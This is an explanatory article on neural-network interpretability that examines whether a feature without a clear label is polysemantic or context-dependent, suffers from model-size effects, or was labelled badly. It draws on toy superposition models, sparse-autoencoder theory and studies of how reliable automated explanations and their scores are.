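# When a feature has no clear label: telling polysemanticity and context dependence from effects of model size

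## What a feature label is, and what can blur it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Researchers try to attach a meaning to a single unit among those numbers by looking at the passages where its value is high and describing in a few words what the passages have in common. The unit is called a feature, the description is its label (or explanation), and the network under study is the subject model.

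Sometimes no label fits a feature. Suppose a researcher expects a feature to stand for obligation because it is active on "shall" and "must" in contracts. One run of the labelling software produces "legal duties", another "formal modal verbs", and another "function words in official documents". The feature is inactive on "you gotta" and "I have to" in chat messages. The subject model is small, so the researcher concludes that small models have blurry features. If it had been large, the researcher might have concluded that large models are too complicated for short labels. Model size is a somewhat suspect explanation here because it could account for the missing label either way. The feature may instead respond to several unrelated things, it may respond to obligation only in legal prose, or the labels may describe an orderly feature poorly. The question is what a researcher may conclude from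 the missing label, and in particular when model size is the cause.

### Neurons and dictionary features

Two kinds of unit commonly get labels. The simpler kind is the neuron. Current language models mostly follow the transformer design, which contains blocks that multiply an incoming list of numbers h by a table of weights W, add constants b, and pass each result through a simple non-linear function φ:

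m = φ(Wh + b)

Each entry of m is one neuron. At every token (a word or a piece of a word), the neuron takes a new value, called its activation. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*.

Neurons come with the model. Dictionary features do not; researchers obtain them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the subject model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two layers. The encoder takes the activations x at one token and computes a value for each dictionary feature i:

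fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum, in which every dictionary feature contributes its own direction dᵢ and c is a constant:

x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the values fᵢ(x). Because of the penalty, most of the values are zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active at any one token. The researcher chooses the number of dictionary features, called the dictionary width, before training.

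Researchers train sparse autoencoders because neurons often respond to mixtures of features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the overlapping features, but the result needs to be checked for each one because a dictionary feature can be as mixed as a neuron.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reserve it for the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defines it as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. For questions about labelling, a feature can simply be any single internal unit that someone labels,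 whether a neuron or a dictionary feature.

### How a feature gets its label

People can label features by hand, but not when a dictionary has millions of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do the labeling, and most later work follows their approach. The version by Paulo and colleagues works as follows.

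1. Run a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) through the subject model and record where each feature is active.
2. For one feature, pick passages that activate it. Paulo and colleagues take 40 passages of 32 tokens each, emphasise the active tokens and add their activation strengths. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages and writes the label.
3. Give the label to a language model that acts as scorer, together with other passages, and measure how well it can predict from the label alone where the feature is active. The result is the explanation score.

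Three scoring methods are the most common. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, described its labelling software in a July 2024 blog post. For detection, it draws five activating passages from each tenth of the activation range and adds twenty random passages in which the feature is inactive. Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Some passages have marks around the tokens where the feature is active, others have marks around the wrong tokens, and the scorer must pick out the correctly marked passages. Simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, demands the most of the scorer, which must predict an activation value for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

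*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) expresses detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC. For detection, this is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen passage that activates the feature above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A useless label therefore gets a detection score of 0.5, which is equivalent to a simulation score of 0.

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, which helps clarify what a "vague" label is. A label can cover cases where the feature is inactive, or miss cases where it is active. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 100 times, 20 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't", so the feature is active 30 times. The label "the word stop" covers all 30 of these cases, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers the other 70, so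 its precision is only 30%. The label "stop after don't" is always right when it applies, but it misses 10 of the 30 cases. Both labels are faulty even though the feature follows a simple rule.

The scoring methods do not penalize these faults equally, and a label can score well even if it omits the context the feature depends on. EleutherAI points out that a simulator given the label "the word stop" could predict activity at every "stop" and still reach a high correlation. Detection should do better because it includes passages where the feature is inactive, but if those are drawn at random from the corpus, few will contain "stop", and the broad label will pass.

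### Mixed features, context-dependent features and ambiguous words

A feature is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. Any short label that covers all four would also cover much else. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour in connection with both. By that test, finding that unrelated passages activate a neuron is a reason to suspect polysemanticity, but proving it requires an experiment on the model.

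A context-dependent feature responds to one thing, but only or mainly in certain surroundings. Bricken and colleagues also report features of this kind, including one for the word "the" in mathematical text. Such a feature has a clear label, though it is longer than an explainer may write. If the explainer writes only "the word 'the'", the fuzzing score will barely drop, because the marks are still on the right word. The detection score will drop more, because almost any English passage where the feature is inactive contains "the", and the scorer will wrongly accept it. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both scores because a label that names the token but omits the context tends to do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, especially when the token is common.

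One kind of context is register, a variety of language tied to a situation, such as legal prose, casual chat or code comments. "The tenant shall vacate the premises" and "you gotta be out by Friday" express much the same duty in two registers. A feature that is active on the legal sentence and inactive on the casual one depends on register. Register differs from topic, since two friends can chat about a lease, but the text collections that researchers use seldom separate the two. For example, Dravid and colleagues sort passages into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. A feature that is more active on their "formal" category may be responding to the style or the subject matter.

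A mixed feature is also easy to confuse with an ambiguous word. "Fire" can mean flames, the shooting of a gun or dismissal from a job. Linguists call such a word polysemous. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for words and uses "polysemantic" for activations. A feature that is active on "fire" in the sense of dismissal, and also on "sacked" and "laid off", has one meaning even though the word has three. Context determines which sense the word has, and the feature's activation depends on that sense. A feature that is active on "sacked" and on cake recipes is polysemantic, though no ambiguous word is involved.

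A feature that is active on "fire" in all its senses is a harder case. It tracks a spelling, which one could call a single thing, but Minegishi and colleagues would not. They test dictionaries on pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" where astronauts walk and "space" between someone's teeth, and count an error whenever the same dictionary feature is the most active one for both meanings. This rule is sensible for finding out whether a dictionary separates meanings, but it would be wrong for a feature whose function in the model is to recognise a string of letters.

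### The question of grain

The disagreement over "fire" is about how finely to divide categories, and it arises for every feature. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the categories are as broad as "mammal" but two if they are species. They add that the number of meanings a researcher finds also depends on which inputs they try and the procedure for judging them. They decline to treat "monosemantic" (having one meaning) and "polysemantic" as fixed formal terms.

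In their own procedure, the instructions partly determine whether a neuron counts as having one meaning. For vision models, they show a language model, GPT-5.4, the twenty images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether one visual feature explains them all. They instruct it to accept low-level patterns such as stripes or curved edges even if the objects in the images differ, so a neuron that responds to zebras and to pedestrian crossings can count as having one meaning. The same neuron would count as mixed if they had asked for a single kind of object.

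The distinction is still meaningful. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and no ordinary category includes both while excluding most other things. But some level of generality is always wide enough to unite any two inputs ("things one can photograph"), so a researcher who chooses the level after seeing the passages can conclude either that a feature has one meaning or that it has several. It is sounder to choose the level beforehand and use it for every feature in a comparison. Otherwise, a change of level between a small model and a large one will look like an effect of size.

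### Three sizes and four causes

"Size" can mean at least three things here. The first is the number of parameters or neurons in the subject model. The second is the width of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which can change while the subject model stays the same. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet. If a feature looks blurred in the narrow dictionary and clean in the wide one, the size of the subject model cannot be the reason. The third is the size of the models that explain and score the features. A more capable explainer may find a pattern that a weaker one missed in the same passages. Bills and colleagues rightly ran separate experiments on the size of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator.

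In practice, several of these tend to change at once. Van der Ben and colleagues study two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They used public sparse autoencoders for Pythia but had to train their own for Apertus, at a different layer. To get roughly 250 active features, they sampled 300 candidates from Pythia and 2,000 from Apertus. These choices are reasonable for testing the scores, which is their purpose. But someone who attributed every difference between the two sets of labels to model size would also be including any effects of the different autoencoders, layers and sampling.

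Four candidate causes, then, can stand behind a label that is vague, unstable or absent:

- The feature is mixed. It responds to unrelated things, and no short description covers them.
- The feature depends on context. It responds to one thing in some surroundings, and the label leaves the surroundings out or the researcher tested it elsewhere.
- The size of the subject model is responsible, or the measurements at two sizes are not comparable. Either way the blur is a scale artefact.
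- The labelling is faulty. The explainer saw unrepresentative passages, or was too weak, or the scorer misjudged a good label.

Even a careful researcher can label a feature badly. Paulo and colleagues note that passages from the top of the activation range tend to yield a narrow label, while passages spread evenly over the range can yield one too broad to mean much, so two competent researchers may disagree about the same feature. Some features also make sense only through their effect on the output. EleutherAI describes one that is active on assorted function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern, and that makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. An explainer that sees only the activating passages is unlikely to label it correctly. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no word, in which case a feature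 could have a single meaning and still have no label.

All four causes can apply to the same feature. Mixing and context dependence describe what the feature does, model size is a possible reason why it does it, and labelling concerns how well anyone has described it. For example, a small subject model may have had too few neurons to give obligation one of its own, and so may have combined it with, say, dates. The obligation feature is then mixed because the model is small. If it also doesn't respond to casual speech, it depends on register as well, and if the explainer was given only contracts, the label will mention neither the dates nor the limit to legal prose. A stronger explainer with better passages would improve the label, but the feature would be just as mixed.

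## Theory: what limited capacity predicts about mixed features

A small model might well merge obligation with dates because it has too few neurons to represent them separately. This idea comes from experiments on networks small enough to understand completely. Those experiments partly support it, but mixed neurons also appeared in networks that had enough neurons to keep features separate.

### Why concepts share dimensions

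Theorists also use "feature" for a property of the input, such as "this token states a duty". "Concept" is a better word for those properties here, since "feature" already means a unit that someone labels.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks on artificial data in which they knew every concept. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per concept. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

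h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of the table W is the direction in which the network stores concept i. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on concept i counts.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important concepts in perpendicular directions and drops the others. With the ReLU, it can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. How many it stores depends on sparsity. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a network has two dimensions for five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts are active all the time, the network gives each of the two most important its own dimension and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four concepts as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite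 directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

In the smallest case, with two concepts and one dimension, the network can store the first concept alone (h = x₁) or both in opposite directions (h = x₁ − x₂). If it stores both and only one is active, the sign of h identifies it, the ReLU sets the other output to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. Suppose the concepts are independent and equally important, and each is active with probability p. Storing both then gives an average total squared error of p²/3. Dropping one gives p/3 − p²/4, because the network can still output the missing concept's average value. At p = 1, dropping one gives a much smaller error than storing both (0.08 against 0.33), but at p = 0.1 its error is larger (0.031 against 0.003).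 The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, and storing both is better whenever p is lower.

Unequal importance changes which concepts are worth packing. At p = 0.1, with the first concept's importance set to 1, adding the second is worthwhile if its importance is above roughly 0.06. Below that, the interference outweighs its value. Rare concepts therefore get packed together, and the least important ones may be left out.

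Any rotation of h would work equally well in the network above, so a dimension that several concepts share is not yet a mixed neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied a second ReLU to h, which makes each of its entries a neuron, and trained networks with ten concepts and five neurons. When every concept was active at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When concepts were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 8% and below, every neuron was mixed. Since every network had five neurons, changing how often the concepts appeared in the data was enough to change all the neurons from monosemantic to mixed.

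The groupings also depended on whether concepts occurred together. Concepts that never did tended to end up in opposite directions, while those that always did got perpendicular directions when there was enough room and neighbouring ones when there was less. When there was room for only one of two concepts that always occurred together, the network stored their sum. Such a blend would be hard to spot in a language model. A mixture of academic citations and Korean text is easy to notice, but duties and formal wording share so many sentences that a label for either would look nearly right for a blend of the two.

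Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### What more neurons change

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) built a toy network in which they could change the number of neurons without changing anything else. The network receives 512 concepts randomly compressed into 64 numbers and has to recover the concepts. They presented the concepts one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single concept accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

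Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons. They also had lower error, but once the neurons outnumbered the concepts, adding more barely reduced the error and mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that networks mix features to compensate for having too few neurons for their task. This is the toy models' most direct support for attributing a missing label to model size.

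The same experiments also give reasons to be cautious about the size explanation. The share of clean neurons, as opposed to their number, peaked at one neuron per concept and then declined, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the largest networks needed longer training. Differences between networks of the same size are harder to reconcile with the size explanation. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of concepts, at different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights). All reached the same error, but at the highest rate 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one clean neuron each, while at low rates many neurons stayed mixed. Starting training with negative values for the constants b made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate.

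So a network can have mixed neurons that it doesn't need. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Lecomte and colleagues, who hold that polysemanticity can arise incidentally even when the network has enough capacity to give each feature its own neuron.

Some mixed neurons in these networks also had a function. With 64 numbers in the input, even the cleanest networks had a band of 65 neurons that responded to most concepts. The band had 33 neurons with 32 input numbers and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that it mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Their account gives no reason to think that these neurons would split into clean ones in a wider layer.

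### Which concepts get a clean neuron first

Jermyn and colleagues could give their networks more neurons than concepts because they had made only 512 concepts. Language probably has no such limit. Dravid and colleagues assume that a network with N neurons always represents more than N concepts, and work out which concepts have a neuron mostly dedicated to them. They built this theoretical model to explain the number of Rosetta neurons, which are neurons whose activation pattern recurs in independently trained networks. The theoretical model is just as useful for thinking about labels.

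Rank the concepts by importance, with r = 1 the most important, and let importance fall as a power law:

wᵣ = C r^(−β), with β > 1

Now take the neuron that represents concept r most cleanly. Its isolation score sᵣ is the variance that concept r contributes to the neuron, divided by the variance from everything else (other concepts plus a fixed amount of noise). At sᵣ = 1, the concept accounts for half of the variation. At sᵣ = 0, no neuron isolates the concept at all, though the model may still represent it across many neurons. The best use of limited neurons is then the solution to

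maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the concept. The measurement reduces the variance of our uncertainty about the concept from 1 to 1/(1 + sᵣ), which is an information gain of ½ log(1 + sᵣ). The gain grows more slowly at higher scores, so raising the score from 1 to 3 adds only as much information as raising it from 0 to 1. The budget is linear because the total variance of N neurons is at most proportional to N and each neuron has some irreducible noise. The constant κ combines the variance limit and the noise level.

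At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every concept that has any. Setting the derivative equal to a common value λ gives

wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ) = λ, so 1 + sᵣ = C r^(−β) / λ

The score reaches zero at some cutoff rank r₀, which means that λ = C r₀^(−β). Substituting this gives

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r up to r₀, and 0 beyond

The budget determines the cutoff. With β = 2, and treating rank as continuous,

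κN = ∫ (r₀²/r² − 1) dr from 1 to r₀ = r₀(r₀ − 1) − (r₀ − 1) = (r₀ − 1)²

A budget of κN = 100 therefore puts the cutoff at rank 11, and four times as many neurons move it to rank 21.

| Rank of the concept | Isolation at κN = 100 | Isolation at κN = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 440 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 26.56 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 5.89 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The concept at rank 8 accounts for 47% of the variation in its best neuron in the small model and 85% in the large one. An explainer would probably struggle to label that concept's best neuron in the small model and find a decent label in the large one. The concept at rank 30 has no clean neuron in either model. Whether the larger model gives a researcher a clearer label therefore depends on which concept they follow.

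Rank 30's score rises above zero once κN passes 29² = 841. It reaches 5.89, the score rank 8 has in the large model, at about κN = 6,045, which is sixty times the small model's budget. Any fixed rank follows the same pattern, because s(r) grows without limit as N grows. But there are always more concepts at ranks below it. In the example, the number of neurons quadruples while the number of concepts with any isolation only about doubles, and the gap widens with further growth. A researcher who follows one concept from small models to large ones should therefore see it get cleaner, while one who samples neurons at random should find a larger proportion of them mixed.

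Dravid and colleagues expect rare, specialised patterns to sit low in the ranking, so larger models should have clean neurons for more of them. "Obligation in contracts" could be one such pattern. If so, a context-dependent feature that is active on "shall" in a lease but inactive on "gotta" in a chat might exist because the model is large rather than because it is small.

These numbers depend on the theory's assumptions, most of all the power law. If all concepts were equally important and the model represented four concepts per neuron at every size, the best allocation would give every concept the same score, κ/4, and growth would not make features any less mixed. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues behave much like this when concepts are equally important and far outnumber the dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubles the number of stored concepts, so the number of concepts per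 dimension stays the same. The choice of β = 2 is at least plausible. In the theory, the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), and the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 that Dravid and colleagues measured for Rosetta neurons would put β between about 1.4 and 2.

The model also covers only single neurons. A concept with an isolation score of zero may still have its own direction across many neurons, which a sparse autoencoder could find. The same subject model can therefore have a mixed neuron at rank 30 and a clean dictionary feature for the same concept.

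The derivation finds the best allocation and assumes that a trained network reaches it. Dravid and colleagues say they have yet to derive their results from the dynamics of training. They ran simulations, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations confirm that their matching procedure picks out clean neurons, but can't show that training would produce the allocation. The learning-rate results of Jermyn and colleagues are a reason to doubt that training always does.

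Dravid and colleagues also ignore correlations between concepts, and they assume that each model mixes the less important ones in its own way. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the toy networks, where correlations strongly influenced which concepts were mixed together. If two language models learned the same mixture of duty and formal wording, the mixed neuron would appear in both and be mistaken for a neuron that represents a single concept.

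### Mixing that comes from the dictionary

Dictionary features can be mixed for a reason that has nothing to do with a shortage of neurons in the subject model. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat the sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a compressed message. They suppose that each activation vector x is the sum of the directions v of the concepts present, and they define three quantities:

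- The rate R is the average number of dictionary features active at once.
- The distortion D is the average squared error of the reconstruction.
- The polysemanticity P is the average over dictionary features of 1 − max cos²(d, v), where d is the dictionary feature's direction and the maximum runs over all concepts.

A dictionary feature that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to P. One that lies halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5, and an equal blend of three scores 0.67.

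Their central function, R*(D₀, P₀), is the lowest rate that any autoencoder in a given class can achieve with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. The main theorem is that loosening P₀ never raises R* or the lowest distortion achievable at a fixed rate. The two-line proof is that every autoencoder that meets a strict limit on polysemanticity also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit can only add candidates, and the best of a larger set is at least as good. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but that also makes it weak, because a clean dictionary might not require any increase in rate or distortion.

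Mencattini and colleagues use a toy model with three concepts and only two dictionary features to show when the price is positive. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that out of 1,000 tokens, 100 express a duty in formal wording, 40 are only formal, 10 express only a duty, 150 contain only a date, 10 are formal and contain a date, 10 have all three, and 680 have none. In total, duty occurs 120 times, formality 160 times and dates 170 times.

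The best clean dictionary keeps formality and dates and misses all 120 duties. Its features are active 330 times. Now replace the formality feature with a joint one that is active when duty and formality occur together and that writes both into the reconstruction. This dictionary misses the 10 lone duties and the 50 cases of formality without duty, 60 errors in all, with only 280 activations. It is more accurate and sparser. In general, if i is the concept that the clean dictionary drops and j the one it would merge with i, the joint feature wins when

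p(i, j) + p(i, j, k) > p(j) + p(j, k)

where p(i, j) is the probability that exactly those two concepts are present, and so on. In the example the comparison is 110 against 50. What counts is how often concepts occur together, and Mencattini and colleagues show that the joint feature can win even when the concepts are statistically uncorrelated.

A second theorem shows that if the best autoencoder at a given rate is mixed, any clean one that reconstructs as well must have a higher rate. The theorem assumes that the best autoencoder is mixed, and whether it is depends on the data. In a clean dictionary, each correct activation adds one to the rate and removes one from the distortion, so D + R always equals the average number of concepts present, which is 450 per 1,000 tokens in this example. To match the joint dictionary's 60 errors, a clean dictionary would need a third feature and 450 activations,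 compared with the joint dictionary's 280.

The argument doesn't depend on the subject model's size. In the toy model, the concepts have perpendicular directions, which is the ideal case of a subject model with room for all of them and no superposition, yet the dictionary still mixes them. A mixed dictionary feature is therefore not in itself evidence that the subject model was short of space. Size may still matter, because a larger subject model may represent more concepts, leaving a dictionary of the same width with more to capture.

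Judged by activations alone, the joint feature also looks like a context-dependent feature, because it is active on duties in formal text and inactive on duties in casual text. But it adds formality as well as duty to the reconstruction, so by the measure P it is an equal mixture of two concepts. Telling the two kinds of feature apart requires looking at the feature's direction or its effects.

Mencattini and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. They argue that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data, whatever the architecture. The quantitative results behind this assume perpendicular concepts that are either fully present or absent, and dictionary features that are whole-number sums of concepts. They also found the same tradeoff in autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions,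 where the directions cannot all be perpendicular. For real models, they could only test whether existing interpretability scores behave as the theory requires of a measure of polysemanticity. On one set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma model, a score based on automatic labels moved in the opposite direction to the one the theory requires in 89% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, though I would not count this heavily against automatic labels.

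The theorem concerns the cleanest autoencoder possible at a given rate and distortion, but the comparisons were between individual autoencoders that were not trained to be clean.

### When size is the reason

A feature can be polysemantic because the model is too small. In the allocation model with κN = 100, more than half of the variation in the best neuron for the concept at rank 8 comes from other things, because capacity is small. Testing a feature for mixing is therefore still worthwhile when size is the suspected cause, but finding that it is mixed doesn't rule size out.

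But attributing a mixed feature to model size also implies that the mixture would disappear in a larger model trained and examined in the same way. This is true for rank 8 but false for the joint feature in the three-concept dictionary, because the subject model there already represents the concepts separately.

The 1,024-neuron networks trained at low learning rates had neurons to spare, and a different learning rate would have given them more clean neurons at the same size. But a larger network might also have had more clean neurons, since the number tended to rise with width. So although the size explanation requires that a mixture disappear in a larger model, its disappearance doesn't show that the smaller model lacked capacity.

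A feature that stays mixed in a larger model is not decisive either, unless the researcher said beforehand how much larger the model would have to be. Rank 30 stays mixed after a fourfold increase and would be fairly clean after a sixtyfold one, so a defender of the size explanation can always ask for a bigger model. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a concept is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Under that definition, every mixture of concepts resolves at some size. "The model is too small" would then be true of any mixed neuron, so the explanation is informative only if it includes a size at which the label should become clear.

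## Evidence from explanations that disagree

Feature 3295 in layer 4 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. gpt-3.5-turbo generated the label "phrases related to scaling and size adjustments", and gpt-4o-mini generated "terms related to scaling processes in technology or systems". The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary width of 24,576 and is active on about 0.012% of tokens.

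The labels differ in breadth, which is not yet a sign of polysemanticity because neither mentions anything unrelated to scaling. If the broad label is right, the feature should be active on "scale the recipe down for two people". If the narrow label is right, the feature should be inactive there and is context-dependent, responding to scaling only in technical text.

But their agreement on scaling doesn't rule out a mixture, because of how the explainers worked. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind both labels. The explainer reads the five passages that activate the feature most strongly, with each token's activation value, and completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". Five passages is a small sample, all from the top of the activation range, and the wording steers the explainer towards naming one thing.

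### Sources of disagreement

Labels for one feature can differ because an explainer's wording varies between runs, because two explainers produce different labels from the same passages, because the labels are based on different passages, or because the feature is mixed. To isolate one of these causes, a researcher changes it and keeps everything else the same.

| Possible source | What to change | What to keep the same |
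|---|---|---|
| Chance in one explainer's answers | Only the run | Explainer, instructions, passages |
| The choice of explainer | The explainer, with several runs of each | Instructions, passages |
| The sample of passages | The random draw | Explainer, instructions, corpus, activation range, number of passages |
| A real mixture | The group of passages to be labelled | Explainer, instructions, level of generality |

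Repeated runs of each explainer should come first, because the other comparisons depend on them. If gpt-3.5-turbo read the same five passages ten times and mentioned technology in four of its labels, the difference between the two labels on Neuronpedia could be chance. It would then be no evidence that the explainers differ, let alone that the feature is mixed. If each explainer is consistent but the two still disagree, passages that fit only one of the labels, such as the recipe, are the useful ones.

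Disagreement caused by sampling is harder to distinguish from disagreement caused by a mixed feature, because a mixed feature's label depends more on which passages are sampled. Suppose 80% of the passages that activate a feature are about duties and 20% are about dates. If the explainer receives five of them at random, all five will be about duties in 33% of draws (0.8⁵), and the label will omit dates. Other draws will include at least one passage about dates, and the label may become "duties and deadlines" or something vaguer. Labels for a feature with one meaning can disagree in a similar way if its passages vary in topic. A larger sample helps distinguish the two cases. With 40 passages, the chance of missing the dates is about 1 in 7,500, so labels for the mixed feature should settle on the same two subjects, and labels for the feature with one meaning should settle on one.

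This works only when the passages are drawn at random. If duties always activate the feature more strongly than dates, the top five passages will all be about duties, and every run of every explainer may return the same label. Agreement between labels is therefore weak evidence of a single meaning unless the passages cover the whole activation range.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the steps of the procedure matter, though for explanation scores rather than for the labels themselves. They changed one step at a time and computed the intraclass correlation:

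ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the step changes. An ICC of 1 means the step makes no difference, and an ICC of 0 means a feature's score in one condition does not help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B |
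|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Drawing a new sample from the same corpus changed which features scored best far more than switching explainers did. Switching to a new corpus also had a large effect, but in that case the feature itself may depend on the kind of text. The ten features with the best detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average score over all features hardly moved under most changes, so a researcher who reports only averages would not notice the instability.

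In the bottom row, rewording a label barely changes its detection score. So if two labels for one feature get clearly different detection scores from the same scorer on the same passages, they probably differ in content. We can't infer this from fuzzing scores, because their ICC under rewording was only 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the labels using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The labels had similar embeddings even where their scores for predicting the feature varied a lot.

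### How PRISM looks for several meanings

Most labelling methods produce one description per feature, so a feature that mixes several meanings can only show up as vagueness or disagreement. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces five descriptions per feature.

1. Run a large web corpus through the subject model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. Keep 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the averages.
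2. Turn the excerpts into sentence embeddings and sort them into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each excerpt to the nearest cluster centre.
3. From each cluster, take the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, put brackets around the most active tokens, and have a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) write one label.
4. Turn the five labels into embeddings s₁ to s₅ and average the cosine similarity over the ten pairs:

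similarity = (1/10) Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over i < j

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Kopf and colleagues read a low average cosine as a sign of polysemanticity and a high one as a sign of a single meaning.

Each label is tested separately. Gemini writes ten texts that include the label's concept, and the subject model processes them along with 1,000 random control texts. The score is an AUC, here the probability that the feature's average activation is higher on a randomly chosen one of the ten texts than on a randomly chosen control text. The test covers about 60 features in each of four models, and the results are compared with those for single labels from other methods.

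| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's most impressive result, 0.85 against 0.64 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, uses only the best of its five labels, which gives it an advantage over a method with one attempt. On average, PRISM's labels do about as well as the single ones.

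Two controls show how large the advantage of choosing the best of five labels is. In one, Kopf and colleagues filled the clusters with random sentences and had Gemini label those. In the other, they gave each feature labels that belonged to other features. The best of five still scored 0.68 with random sentences and 0.65 with borrowed labels, so the best of five irrelevant labels scores about as well as one genuine label.

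The averages allow a fairer comparison. If the best of five labels scores 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for both controls. PRISM's additional labels therefore contain some information about when a GPT-2 XL neuron is active, but they could all describe parts of one meaning.

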